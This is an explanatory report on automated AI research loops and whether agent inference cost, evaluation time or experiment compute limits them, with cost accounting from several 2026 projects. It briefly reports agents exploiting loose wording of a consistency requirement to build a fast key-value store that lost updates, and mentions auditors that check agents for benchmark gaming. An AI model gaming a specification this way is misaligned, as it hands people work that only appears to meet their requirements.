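# Inference cost, evaluation time and experiment compute as limits on automated AI research

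## The automated research loop and the three things that can limit it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Usually a language model does this work as an agent, which means that it uses tools over many steps. The agent works in a loop. It proposes a candidate, which is one change that might make a model more capable or cheaper to train, such as a new training recipe, architecture, optimizer or program. It then writes the code, launches a run on one or more AI chips, waits, reads the score and decides what to try next.

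The loop can be very simple. Fortune (2026) described a version by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which the agent has a metric to optimize, a fixed time limit for each experiment, and a plain text file that sets out its task, what it must not change and when to stop. Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that Google, Microsoft and other labs had already used to automate series of experiments. More elaborate versions divide the work among several agents. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a loop for building data systems such as key-value stores, with separate agents for planning, coding and criticism, and an auditor that periodically checks whether the others are gaming the benchmark. In that loop, ordinary scripts take the measurements without using a language model.

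According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

The loop draws on three resources. Inference cost is the cost of running the agents that do the research, measured in dollars or in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Some experiments also run a language model, for instance to test how well it answers questions after a change in its training, but that sampling counts as part of the experiment, not as inference cost. Evaluation time is the time from launching a candidate to getting a usable score, including any training the candidate needs. Scoring time is the part spent only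 on measuring the finished candidate. Experiment compute means the chips that train, sample from and score candidates. Researchers measure it in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. A company's R&D compute covers both the experiments and the agents' inference, but not the final training run or the chips that serve customers.

Evaluation time is different from experiment compute, though the two are easy to confuse because a long experiment usually uses many GPU-hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the compute needed to evaluate one new architecture on The Well, a scientific machine learning benchmark, at about 960 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip. That is forty days on one chip, but it could be one day on forty chips if the work splits evenly, for the same number of GPU-hours. Other delays do not shrink this way.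 Zheng and colleagues needed roughly four hours to benchmark one candidate across its configurations, during which the agents used no tokens, and their loop ran for weeks. Several machines could split the configurations, but a data system still has to warm up and settle before its speed can be measured reliably.

Forecasters need to know which resource limits the loop because each limit eases under different conditions. If the limit is inference cost, cheaper models remove it, and the loop may help produce them. If it is experiment compute, progress depends on how many chips a company can buy and power. If it is evaluation time, even a company with unlimited money has to wait for its runs to finish.

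Forecasts differ widely on this point. Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra also stresses that research labour is only one input, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters gave an 18 percent chance that AI would advance as much in two of the coming years as it did from 2018 to 2024, in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop where participants with strong views expected either rapid automation or a plateau, and held assumptions that could explain away evidence for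 the other view.

### Throughput and serial rounds

Some simple accounting connects the three resources to the speed of the loop. Throughput is the number of candidates that the loop tests per day, and it has two caps:

candidates per day ≤ daily inference budget ÷ token cost per candidate

candidates per day ≤ GPU-hours available per day ÷ GPU-hours per candidate

The lower cap sets the throughput, assuming that enough agents work side by side to keep the chips busy. Serial rounds are the number of times per day that a result can inform the next choice:

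serial rounds per day = 24 ÷ (agent time + run time + scoring time)

All three times are in hours. Agent time is how long the agent takes to read the last result, choose a candidate and write its code. Outsiders often lack the numbers for these formulas. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), auditors found almost no disclosure of inference cost in well-known agent benchmark papers.

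More chips raise throughput but do not automatically raise the number of serial rounds. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) worked on machine-learning competitions where training and evaluating a model can take hours. They estimate that an agent that waits for each run to finish can test only about 1 to 20 candidates per day on the heavy tasks. Their system gives each of eight workers its own GPU and assigns a new task as soon as the worker is free, which yields about eight times the throughput. But a three-hour run still takes three hours with eight workers. If an improvement consists of four changes, and each depends on the score of the one before, it takes four consecutive runs, however many others run in parallel.

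How much this slows research depends on the problem. An agent that wants the best of fifty learning rates loses little by trying them all at once, but one looking for a new architecture probably loses more, because it would have to choose all fifty candidates before seeing any results. Toner and colleagues call this dependence on earlier results serial experimentation. In many fields, they argue, even the best experts cannot solve a problem by reasoning alone and have to use the results of one experiment to design the next. They raise this mainly about fields outside AI, but an AI researcher is in the same position when nobody can predict the outcome of a training run.

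Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws a similar distinction on a larger scale. It asks whether software progress, which means getting more capability from the same chips through better algorithms, data and training methods, could drive further software progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. The paper identifies two major obstacles. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of AI could take months. The paper argues that both obstacles have plausible workarounds, because better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient.

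### Which limit binds

The binding limit is the input for which a small increase, with the others held fixed, would speed up progress most. It may not be the input that costs the most.

In an invented example, each candidate costs $2 in tokens and uses one GPU for 10 hours at $3 per GPU-hour, for a total of $32. The agent needs 15 minutes per candidate, and scoring takes negligible time.

| Change | Cost per candidate | Serial rounds per day |
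| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $32 | 2.3 |
| Token price halves | $31 (3% less) | 2.3 |
| Agent becomes instantaneous | $32 | 2.4 |
| Run time and GPU-hours halve | $17 (47% less) | 4.6 |

If the lab can move money freely between tokens and chips, GPU-hours are the limit that matters here, and they are also the largest expense. If the budgets are separate, tokens can become the limit instead. Suppose the lab rents eight chips for $576 a day and allows its agents $20 a day in tokens. The chips could test 19 candidates a day, but the token budget covers only 10. Chips make up 97 percent of the bill, yet a ninth chip would not increase throughput, while another $20 a day in tokens would raise it from 10 candidates a day to 19.

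Time can produce the same mismatch. Suppose the lab lifts the token allowance and doubles its chips to sixteen. Its chip bill doubles and it can test 38 candidates per day, but it still gets only 2.3 rounds per day. If the search needs successive rounds more than it needs extra candidates per round, most of the added money is wasted. Suppose instead that each run could spread over ten chips and finish in one hour. The lab would then get 19 rounds per day with the same GPU-hours per candidate. But relieving one limit tends to make another more important, and the agent's 15 minutes, which hardly mattered before, would take up a fifth of every round.

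Real projects vary about as widely as these invented ones. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where an agent improved programs that play cooperation games, the simulations for one evaluation took 15 to 30 seconds. The researcher agent was the largest expense and took 25.6 of the 62.2 elapsed hours (41 percent). Most of the remaining time went to a second language model that wrote game strategies inside the experiments. By contrast, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) ran roughly 150 jobs in about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, or about two jobs per day.

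### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call the cap that a slow step puts on the whole Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the total time speeds up by a factor s and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1 ÷ (1 − p). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on hardware design, gives an example in which generating a design takes 20 percent of the time. A generator 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast one would make it 1.25 times faster. In the invented example above, the agent's 15 minutes are 2.4 percent of a round, so a faster agent can speed up the round by at most about 2.5 percent. For the cooperation games, where the agent takes 41 percent of the time, the process could become up to 1.7 times faster.

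Zheng and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that stronger models are unlikely to fix slow research loops, because warm-up periods and configuration sweeps take just as long whichever model wrote the code. They grant that stronger models may need fewer iterations, which is a gap in the argument from Amdahl's law because the law assumes a fixed amount of work. An agent that reaches the same result in five runs instead of fifty speeds up the research tenfold without shortening any run.

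Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps follow one another. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that elapsed time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. An agent that prepares its next candidates while earlier runs are still going may add almost nothing to that path. Making such an agent faster then saves little or no time, which is less than the formula predicts. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with the more hopeful Gustafson's law, under which extra processors, or here extra agents, can do more work in the same time even when they can't finish a fixed job sooner. For the research loop, that means more throughput with the same number of serial rounds.

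AI researchers seem to expect a slow step of this kind. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and think 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The main takeaway was that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. The sample is small, and economists disagree about how far labour can substitute for compute.

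The slow step may be coming up with good ideas rather than any of the three resources. Toner and colleagues use the term "Amdahl's law model" for a future in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments but can't come up with new research programmes, so progress is limited by how fast people can do so. The accounting above leaves this out because it counts candidates regardless of quality. Suppose the invented lab tests 19 candidates per day and one in a hundred is a real improvement. It then finds one improvement about every five days. If its agents had better research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and one candidate in twenty succeeded, it would find about one per day with the same tokens, chips and hours.

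There is some evidence that weak proposals can limit a loop. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents generated candidates from fixed prompts, and more sophisticated search algorithms did not do statistically significantly better than a simple greedy search. They add that noise in the scores makes this finding harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent system $50 to build an optimized key-value store, and it produced a fast one that lost some of the updates written to it, because the agents had exploited gaps in the wording of the consistency requirement. A larger budget would probably have produced a faster store with the same fault.

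## What the agents' inference costs compared with the experiments they run

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) itemises the costs of one automated research project, so it is a good starting point for comparing the cost of agents with the cost of the experiments they launch. Most of the team work at ByteDance, a Chinese technology company. They built a software environment, also called Athanor, and ran a trial in which four agents used it to do post-training research for 104 hours. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a model that follows instructions and solves problems.

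### The Athanor project

The agents started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters. The four agents were copies of Claude Opus 5.5 working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and each had a server with eight GPUs, for 32 in total. Their goal, given in a single sentence, was to get the highest possible score on a set of six tests. They could use public datasets and read the web, but they could not call or download another model to teach theirs, and nobody gave them research advice. Athanor ran their jobs, kept test questions out of the training data and scored the resulting models with an evaluator that the agents could not alter.

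The agents raised the model's average score on the six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Alibaba's own post-trained version. Zhou and colleagues also kept a second set of tests, not disclosed to the agents, with different questions on the same skills. On these, the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for Alibaba's version.

These leads are well within the noise, so the result is a draw. It also depends on one test, of multi-step tasks in a simulated household, where the agents' model does much better than Alibaba's. The agents' model is worse at mathematics and logic. Without the household test, it would be 3.7 points behind on the visible tests and 4.2 behind on the hidden ones, under the scoring rules that applied during the project. Alibaba's dedicated reasoning model of the same size scores far higher, with 80.5 on the visible tests and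 63.0 on the hidden ones. Still, Athanor's starter code with its default settings reaches only 36.4 on the visible tests, so the agents' research accounts for a large part of the gain.

The agents used known methods. They trained the base model on worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of models from different agents, then trained the merged model on its own best answers. One of the more useful ideas came from reading the model's output. About ten hours in, an agent noticed that its model often repeated itself endlessly when it always picked the most likely next word, which is how the evaluator ran it on five of the six tests. Reinforcement learning didn't fix this because it used randomly sampled answers, which rarely looped. The agent therefore had the model generate about a quarter of its practice answers by always picking the most likely next word. With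 that change and a new set of practice problems, the agent's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and within six hours all four agents were using the change.

### What the project cost

The project cost about $11,800. The agents' inference came to $1,074 at public list prices, or 9 percent of the total. The other $10,800 or so paid for 3,086 GPU-hours at $3.49 each, the median rental price for that class of chip across 41 cloud providers.

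Agent inference cost little partly because the agents were idle most of the time. The four sessions totalled about 416 hours, and the agents were working for about 9 percent of that. Reading and analysing results and deciding what to do took 15 hours in total. The agents spent 87 percent of the time waiting for jobs. They used no tokens while waiting, because Athanor resumed an agent by sending each result into its session when the result was ready. A typical agent turn took 4 seconds, while a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours.

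However, the GPUs sat idle waiting for work from the agents for less than 1 percent of the GPU-hours, so a much faster agent would have finished the same experiments hardly any sooner.

Jobs and evaluations occupied the GPUs for 93 percent of the 3,315 GPU-hours available. Training took 54 percent of the available hours, mostly for reinforcement learning. Sampling took 17 percent, almost all of it to produce answers to train the merged models on. Scoring took the other 22 percent. At the same rental price, scoring cost about $2,500, more than twice as much as the agents' inference. The agents requested 255 full evaluations, at about $10 each. Some were repeats, because the scores were noisy. When the agents rescored 23 of their best models, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones for 19 of them.

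Each dollar bought less improvement as the project went on. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost roughly $8,000. Zhou and colleagues think the clearest limit was the number of different ideas the agents tried. Within the first hour, all four agents had picked the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data. They went on to look at only 43 of the 447 available datasets. Two later attempts with other data scored lower, and the agents dropped them. Such similar choices are perhaps unsurprising from four copies of one model, but one project isn't enough to tell whether a team of different models would have done better.

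Using more tokens for a wider search or more careful planning might have helped with that, but lower token prices would not have fixed it. Doubling the token bill would have added 9 percent to the total cost. The team would have recovered that money if the extra tokens had saved a tenth of its GPU-hours, equivalent to about 50 of its 500 jobs.

### The break-even point

A simple formula gives the length of experiment at which agents and experiments cost the same:

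break-even GPU-hours per job = token cost per job ÷ price of one GPU-hour

In the Athanor project, the agents' inference cost $1,074 for 500 jobs, or $2.15 per job. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, $2.15 buys about 0.6 GPU-hours, which is less than five minutes on one of the eight-chip servers. The project used 6.2 GPU-hours per job, which cost about ten times as much as the inference. The 6.2 GPU-hours include evaluations, which Zhou and colleagues count separately from the 500 jobs. Without evaluations, the project used about 4.7 GPU-hours per job, which still cost nearly eight times as much as the inference.

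The same two numbers give inference's share of the total cost:

inference share = break-even GPU-hours ÷ (break-even GPU-hours + actual GPU-hours)

For Athanor this is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 6.2), or 9 percent. If the token cost stayed at $2.15 per job and only the size of the jobs changed, inference would make up 86 percent of the cost for jobs of 0.1 GPU-hours (six minutes on one chip) and 0.6 percent for jobs of 100 GPU-hours. The architecture-research agent in the previous section used about 16 GPU-hours per job, so with Athanor's token cost, inference would have been about 4 percent of its total cost.

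Halving the price of tokens would have cut the Athanor project's total cost by about 4.5 percent, compared with about 45 percent for halving the price of GPU-hours. These figures assume that the agents would have worked in the same way. If tokens became much cheaper, a sensible team would probably use more of them.

### Projects where the agents cost as much as the experiments, or more

The ratio looks very different when the experiments are small. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), an agent has two hours and one H100 chip to build a server that runs a small open language model as fast as possible. The agent does not need to train anything, and it tests a candidate by restarting the server with new settings and timing some requests.

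A complete evaluation of one agent takes 12 two-hour runs on one GPU, three for each of four versions of the task. The 24 GPU-hours cost $47.76 at $1.99 per hour. Tokens for the 12 runs cost from $24 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to $1,597 with Claude Opus 4.7, so the total ran from about $72 to $1,645. Tokens cost more than the GPU for 11 of the 15 agents, and the median agent's tokens cost $83. If each run counts as one job, the break-even point, where GPU time costs as much as tokens, was about 3.5 GPU-hours per job for the median agent and 67 for Claude Opus 4.7.

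Spending more on tokens did not reliably produce better results. Claude Opus 4.7 came 13th of the 15 agents, with an average speed-up of 2.25 times over a basic server. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with 8.08 times for $203 of tokens, and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, reached 6.20 times for $30. The ranking partly measures reliability, because a run that ended with a broken server got no credit for earlier progress.

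A conventional search program called SMAC reached 11.53 times in the same two hours without using any tokens. Claude Opus 4.7's token bill would have rented an H100 for about 800 hours, enough to repeat that search 400 times. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they began with an empty directory, while people had chosen the serving software for SMAC and listed the settings for it to vary. Still, if a test costs a few cents, a lab can try many settings, and tokens are worth buying only if the agent finds something that plain search would miss.

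*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, the project on cooperation games, had even lighter experiments. Its largest expense was the researcher agent, which used roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of context per round. The language model that wrote the game strategies used about 5,000 to 10,000, so the researcher used about ten times as many tokens as its experiments. The ratio in dollars could be higher or lower, because the two models had different prices and providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

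Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) estimate in *ResearchGym* that running their whole benchmark can cost over $300 in tokens and about $360 in GPU time, so inference and experiments cost similar amounts. They took five machine-learning papers from 2025 conferences, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to come up with a method that beat the existing ones. Their main agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, had a $10 token limit and up to 12 hours per run on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. It beat the existing methods in only 1 of 15 runs.

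That estimate probably overstates the agents' share. The GPT-5 runs used an average of $4.31 of tokens on the main part of each task, less than half of their limit. Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest that long training runs took up much of the available time and left the agents little chance to spend more. If each run used its GPU for the full 12 hours at, say, $1.50 an hour, inference would have cost about a quarter as much as the GPU time.

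| Project | Agents' inference | Experiments | Inference ÷ experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues: post-training a small model | $1,074 | $10,800 | 0.1 |
| *INFERENCEBENCH*, cheapest agent (GPT-5.2) | $24 | $48 | 0.5 |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues: whole benchmark, estimated | over $300 | about $360 | about 0.8 |
| *INFERENCEBENCH*, median agent (GPT-5.3 Codex, medium effort) | $83 | $48 | 1.7 |
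| *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, per round | 50,000–100,000 tokens | 5,000–10,000 tokens, plus short simulations | about 10, in tokens |
| *INFERENCEBENCH*, most expensive agent (Claude Opus 4.7) | $1,597 | $48 | 33 |

### What moves the ratio

The difference between Athanor and the lighter projects comes mostly from the length of the runs. The Athanor agents called their model 8,243 times. Each call cost about 13 cents in tokens and led, on average, to $1.31 of GPU time, but a single command could lead to much more. Each agent's first full training run took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours and, if it used all eight chips on the server, cost between $120 and $240. Editing a prompt or a server setting takes about as many tokens as editing a training script, but the test that follows takes only minutes.

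Prompt caching probably matters nearly as much for long projects. A language model has no memory between calls, so it has to process the whole session again each time the agent takes a step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads about 25 million tokens in total over 100 steps and about 100 million over 200. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing the earlier part of the session and charges much less when the model reads that part again.

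The Athanor agents read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache and wrote only 30 million to it, and the average call reread about 550,000 tokens. If three quarters of their $1,074 inference bill paid for this rereading, and cached tokens had a typical discount of 90 percent, the same calls would have cost about $8,300 without the cache. Inference would then have made up over 40 percent of the project's cost instead of 9 percent. Teams can also reduce rereading by keeping sessions short. Garikaparthi and colleagues had their agent write a summary and start a new session whenever the current one approached 140,000 tokens. They did this mainly because the agent forgot more and made more things up in longer sessions, but it also makes each call cheaper.

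The choice of model can change the ratio by more than an order of magnitude, even when the experiments are the same. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, the most expensive agent cost 67 times as much as the cheapest for the same 24 GPU-hours. That agent, Claude Opus 4.7, is an outlier that cost almost 12 times as much as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper attributes to much higher spending per token. Without it, the range is still about ninefold, from $24 to $228. A table like the one above therefore describes particular pairs of model and task at particular prices, and it can go out of date within a year.

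Inference cost also depends on whether an agent uses tokens while it waits. An agent that sleeps until its job finishes spends about the same on inference for a ten-hour run as for a ten-minute one, as the break-even formula assumes. If it keeps checking on the job, each check adds to the cost. At Athanor's average of 13 cents per call, checking once a minute would cost $7.80 an hour, over twice the rent of a single GPU. Checking every ten minutes would cost 78 cents an hour, which is 22 percent of the rent of one GPU but less than 3 percent of the rent of an eight-chip server. For an agent that checks at a fixed rate, longer runs therefore don't push inference's share of the total cost towards zero, but spreading the run over more chips does lower it.

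Garikaparthi and colleagues saw agents waste tokens this way. One agent sent more than 55 messages while monitoring a stalled training job whose log kept showing the same line. They also tried giving their agent a tool for starting background jobs and checking on them. On one of the five tasks, three ordinary runs had cost between $1.14 and $2.63 in tokens, while the run with the tool cost $10 in about three hours and did no better. Checking on jobs can't fully explain the higher cost, because another run on the same task, with a hint about the right method but without the tool, also cost $10, over five hours. Three hours on an H100 would have cost about $6 at the price *INFERENCEBENCH* used, so the tokens for the run with the tool cost more than the GPU time.

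### Mathematics, where the agents are nearly the whole cost

Mathematics is the extreme case, at least when the agents write their proofs in a formal language such as Lean, because a computer can then check every step without a training run. For most proofs, checking takes very little computation compared with finding the proof. In the formula, the actual GPU-hours per job are close to zero and inference's share is close to 100 percent.

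In *Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science (September 2026) reported on one such run. About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and produced a computer-checked proof. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours. The four Athanor agents worked for only about 37 hours in total, and their tokens cost about $29 per working hour. At that rate, 880,000 hours would cost around $25 million. This estimate is very rough, because OpenAI used a different model, does not pay list prices for it, and may not have kept every agent busy throughout.

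If tokens had been ten times cheaper, the Athanor project would have saved 8 percent, whereas a proof search could have used nearly ten times as many agents for the same money. A proof search can also keep thousands of agents busy because their work is checked quickly, while the Athanor agents already spent 87 percent of their time waiting for their jobs. How fast AI has been solving mathematical problems is therefore weak evidence about how fast agents can improve AI models, even though the same models do both kinds of work.

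Some AI research resembles mathematics in this respect. Making a program run faster is one example, since timing it takes seconds or minutes, and rewriting an agent's instructions can be another. In such areas inference cost may well be the limit, and cheaper models would help directly. Research that requires training a model to test each idea is closer to Athanor. Athanor's model was very small, and larger models need more GPU-hours per job, while the agent's work need not grow much.

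### How far to trust the figures

All the dollar amounts rest on list prices, which vary. Zhou and colleagues priced a GPU-hour at $3.49, and *INFERENCEBENCH* priced one at $1.99. At $1.99, inference would be 15 percent of Athanor's cost instead of 9 percent. At $3.49, the median agent in *INFERENCEBENCH* would cost almost exactly as much as its chip instead of 1.7 times as much. Some of the token costs are also estimates, because *INFERENCEBENCH* ran several OpenAI agents through a ChatGPT login and then estimated what their tokens would have cost at official prices.

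A company that develops its own models pays for the chips and power behind its tokens rather than the list price, and it may also pay less than the rental price for the chips that run its experiments. Whether the ratio of inference cost to experiment cost rises or falls depends on which discount is larger. Inside such a company, it makes more sense to compare GPU-hours than dollars, because agents and experiments can compete for the same chips. The $1,074 that the Athanor agents spent on tokens would rent about 310 GPU-hours, a tenth of what their experiments used. If the list price of tokens includes a profit, the agents probably used fewer GPU-hours than that.

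The result also depends on not counting the sampling inside experiments as inference cost. In the Athanor experiments, generating practice answers took 17 percent of the available GPU-hours and scoring took 22 percent. If these counted as inference too, its share of the total cost would rise from 9 percent to about 47 percent, and that still leaves out the answers the model produced during reinforcement learning. A report that a company now uses most of its research chips for inference would therefore not show that its agents are expensive, because the chips could be running experiments.

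The $11,800 Athanor bill also covers only one project. It excludes salaries and the earlier projects that Zhou and colleagues used to find and fix slow steps and confusing commands. It also excludes the cost of the training data. Much of the public data the agents used consisted of answers from stronger models, which other organisations had already paid to generate. If agents had to produce such data themselves, each job would need more GPU-hours, and their own inference would be an even smaller share of the total cost.

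Many papers leave out the numbers needed for this comparison. In an overview of 25 other research benchmarks, Garikaparthi and colleagues give a cost for only 11, ranging from about $1 to about $466, and leave the other 14 blank. Some of those 14 require only ideas and no experiments, but they also include MLE-bench, a widely used test of machine-learning engineering. Outsiders often can't reconstruct the cost either, because they need a record of what the agent did to count the tokens. Of the 24 working systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or the records of the agent's actions needed to reproduce a run.

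The gap also makes it hard to tell how typical Athanor's 9 percent is. Readers could work out the break-even point if a paper gave just its token bill, GPU-hours and number of jobs. These numbers are easy to collect, since Claude Code already tracks its token costs, which is where the $1,074 comes from.

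## How long it takes to get a verdict on each candidate

The Athanor agents spent most of their time waiting, because a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took another 26 minutes. The wait for a result has up to four parts:

evaluation time = queue wait + training time + scoring time + time for repeat runs

Repeat runs are needed because a candidate's score varies slightly between runs, so one good score may be luck. Extra money shortens some parts of the evaluation much more than others.

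### From six minutes to three days per round

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) keeps the wait short by fixing every training run at five minutes. The agent edits a single file containing a small language model and its training code, then runs it on one GPU. A script that the agent may not change measures how well the model predicts unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The agent keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. Because the limit is in minutes, a change that slows down each training step has to make up for the lost steps. Results are comparable only on the same machine, since a faster chip gets more training done in five minutes.

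Five-minute runs allow at most 288 rounds per day. Startup, compilation and the agent's own work lengthen each round, and if they add one minute, the maximum falls to 240.

Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, in which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. At five minutes each, only 576 runs fit into two days one after another, so some probably failed early or ran in parallel.

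The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* had to wait much longer. It designed an image classifier on a shared computing cluster, submitting one job at a time and stopping work until each one finished. Queueing and training took up about 90 percent of the ten-week project. Among jobs that ran for at least five minutes, the median took about 2.5 hours and the longest took six days.

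If each run took 2.5 hours and nothing else took any time, the agent could complete 9.6 rounds per day. It completed about 2.1, or one every 11 hours. A few very long runs explain more of this gap than the queue does. No job had more than two GPUs, so the project's 2,400 GPU-hours took up at least 1,200 of the roughly 1,680 hours that passed. That leaves less than a fifth of the time for queueing, although the queue was the longest part of the wait for many of the short jobs.

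Larger models take longer still. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared changes to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each run took about 16 hours on eight chips for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and about three days on two connected machines for one with 3 billion.

| Loop | Length of one round | Serial rounds per day |
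| --- | --- | --- |
| *autoresearch*, assuming one minute of overhead | 6 minutes | 240 |
| Athanor, one typical training job and one full evaluation | about 2 hours | 12 |
| Ten-week architecture study, average with queue and agent time | about 11 hours | 2.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters, training only | 16 hours | 1.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 3 billion parameters, training only | 3 days | 0.3 |

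### What sets the floor for queueing, scoring and training

A lab could cut the queue wait to zero by keeping spare chips ready for every new job, but idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones. The simplest textbook model of a queue has one machine, with jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. In that model,

average wait = average run time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. For 2.5-hour jobs, the average wait is 2.5 hours if the machine is busy half the time, 10 hours at 80 percent and about two days at 95 percent. A large pool of chips does much better than this, because a job can start on whichever chip becomes free first. But even there, a lab that wants all its chips busy all the time has to accept a queue.

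Scoring is usually easy to speed up. If a test has a thousand separate questions, a thousand chips can work on them at once, so the whole test can take as little time as its slowest question. A lab can also use fewer questions, but the score will be noisier.

Training time has a firmer lower limit, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. Zhao and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter models for 44,000 steps, at about 1.3 seconds per step. Adding chips reduces how much each one computes in a step, but the chips also have to combine their results before the next step can begin, and the time this takes does not shrink. If it takes a tenth of a second per step, twelve times as many chips would cut the run from 16 hours to about 2.5 and use 84 percent more GPU-hours. The run would still take at least 1.2 hours with any number of chips.

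The lab can also feed the model more text in each step and take fewer steps. Past a certain amount of text per step, adding more hardly improves the step, and the number of steps needed stops falling.

### Testing many candidates at once

A lab that can't shorten its runs can do more of them in parallel. How much this helps depends on how much a search gains from throughput alone, and some of the best evidence on that comes from AIRA2, the eight-GPU system by Hambardzumyan and colleagues. Its workers, one per GPU, share a growing collection of solutions. When a worker becomes free, the system usually gives it a high-scoring solution to improve, and sometimes two to combine. No worker waits for the others, so a nine-hour run, the longest the system allows, doesn't delay shorter runs on the other seven GPUs.

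Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the agent AIRA2 on 30 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. The score is a percentile rank, roughly the percentage of public leaderboard entries that the agent would have beaten. With Google's Gemini 3.1 as the language model, AIRA2 averaged 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72 hours. The best rival agent scored 72.7 after 24 hours, but with only one GPU. The team also removed parts of the design one at a time, from a version that used the older Gemini 3.0, to find out which ones mattered.

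| Version, all with Gemini 3.0 | Score after 24 hours | Score after 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, every attempt starts from scratch | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, single prompts instead of multi-step agents | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| 8 GPUs, agents score their own work | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are around 3 to 4 points, so four GPUs did as well as eight. Parallel runs helped much less when the workers could not build on each other's solutions. After 72 hours, a run on eight GPUs that started every attempt from scratch was hardly ahead of a run on one GPU that improved earlier solutions.

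But consecutive rounds seem to have mattered less than one might expect. The agent scored 59.9 after three hours on eight GPUs and 56.8 after 24 hours on one. Both setups used 24 GPU-hours, but the single GPU had time for about eight times as many consecutive rounds, with no measurable benefit. Kaggle competitions may suit parallel search unusually well, because an agent can choose from many well-known recipes without seeing any results first.

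Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to runs with one, two, four and eight workers:

score = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here N is the number of workers, t is the time in hours, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. For a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, the formula gives the highest score with √(γC/β) workers. With the constants for Gemini 3.0, the best use of 24 GPU-hours is four workers for six hours, and a lab that doubles its budget should use about 1.4 times as many workers for about 1.4 times as long. This even split comes partly from the choice of formula, which treats workers and hours alike, and it may not hold far beyond eight workers.

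*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested a team of agents on Karpathy's task. The agents share a log of all results and criticise each other's proposals before running them. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a loss (the model's prediction error) that a single autoresearch agent reached after 65. The team normally has six experiment agents, so it could run 34 experiments in about six consecutive rounds. Running experiments in parallel does not by itself reduce the number needed, so the drop from 65 to 34 probably comes from the shared log and the criticism.

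Parallel runs also make results harder to interpret. The ten-week architecture study ran one experiment at a time so the agent could tell which change caused which result. If two parallel runs each find an improvement, the agent still needs another run to check that the improvements work together.

### Small models and short runs as stand-ins

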